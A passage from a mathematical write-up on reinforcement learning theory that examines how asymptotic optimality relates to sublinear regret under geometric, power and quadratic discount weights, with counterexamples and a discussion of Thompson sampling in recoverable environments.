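where t_0 is a step after which the agent's normalized shortfall stays below ε. At ε = 0.1, the last term is about 55 for geometric weights at every m. For e^(−√t)/√t, it is about 5,600 when m is a million, which is less than 0.6% of m. For quadratic weights, it is 11m, so the bound is useless because regret can never exceed m.

### Power weights still give sublinear regret

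Leike claims that the theorem can fail with a linearly growing horizon, because the policy might repeatedly spend a constant fraction of its horizon exploring. But asymptotic optimality limits how often this can happen. Under quadratic weights, a policy that gives up a reward of 1 at each step from t to 1.1t loses about 9% of its normalized value. The probability of such explorations must therefore tend to zero, and so must the expected reward lost to them as a share of t.

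In fact, the conclusion of the theorem holds for quadratic weights. For each m, compare the agent with a policy that earns the most expected reward over the first m steps and then switches to the best discounted policy. Let d_k be the comparison policy's expected reward at step k minus the agent's, and let D_t be the normalized weighted sum of these differences from step t onward. The formula that expressed A_m in terms of normalized values also applies to these differences:

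regret/m = 2 × (D_1 + … + D_m)/m − D_{m+1}.

1. Recoverability implies that the comparison policy's expected value at a late step t can be at most slightly above the best value available to the agent. Asymptotic optimality implies that the agent's own value is close to that best value. D_t is therefore below any given ε once t is large enough, whatever m is.
2. From step m + 1, the comparison policy acts optimally. By recoverability, its expected value there is at most slightly below the best value available to the agent, so D_{m+1} cannot be far below zero when m is large.
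3. The mean of D_1 to D_m therefore has no positive limit, and subtracting D_{m+1} adds at most a vanishing amount. Since regret is never negative, regret/m tends to zero.

The published proof uses only the upper bound on D_t and allows D_{m+1} to be as low as −1, so it needs a horizon that grows more slowly than t. The argument above works for every non-increasing discount with bounded Γ_k/(kγ_k). Hutter uses the same condition to derive average reward from normalized value.

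The theorem can fail when growth is faster than linear. Suppose an agent with near-harmonic weights can choose a reward of 0 or 1 at every step. It chooses 1 except during bad runs, which last from step 4 to 7, 16 to 31, 256 to 511, 65,536 to 131,071, and so on, each starting at the square of the previous starting step. The environment is recoverable because a reward of 1 is always available. The agent's normalized loss tends to zero, and is about 0.08 at step 65,536 and 0.04 at the start of the next bad run. But by the end of every bad run the agent has lost about half of all possible reward, so its regret is not sublinear.

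Sublinear regret does not imply asymptotic optimality either. Leike and colleagues consider the same choice under geometric weights, with an agent that chooses 0 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret grows logarithmically, but its normalized value is at least 1 − γ below the optimum at each of those steps. Under quadratic weights, the gap at such a step t is about 4/(3t), so the same policy is asymptotically optimal.

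### An agent that meets the policy condition

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one. The agent samples an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon, and then samples again. The proof holds however fast the horizon grows, so it covers quadratic weights. The negative results for power discounts concern deterministic policies, so they do not conflict with this result.

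Thompson sampling therefore has sublinear regret in recoverable environments under geometric weights and under e^(−√t)/√t, as Leike and colleagues conclude. The argument above extends this result to power weights. None of these results gives a rate, so a designer cannot use them to calculate how many steps the agent needs before its average loss falls below a chosen level.
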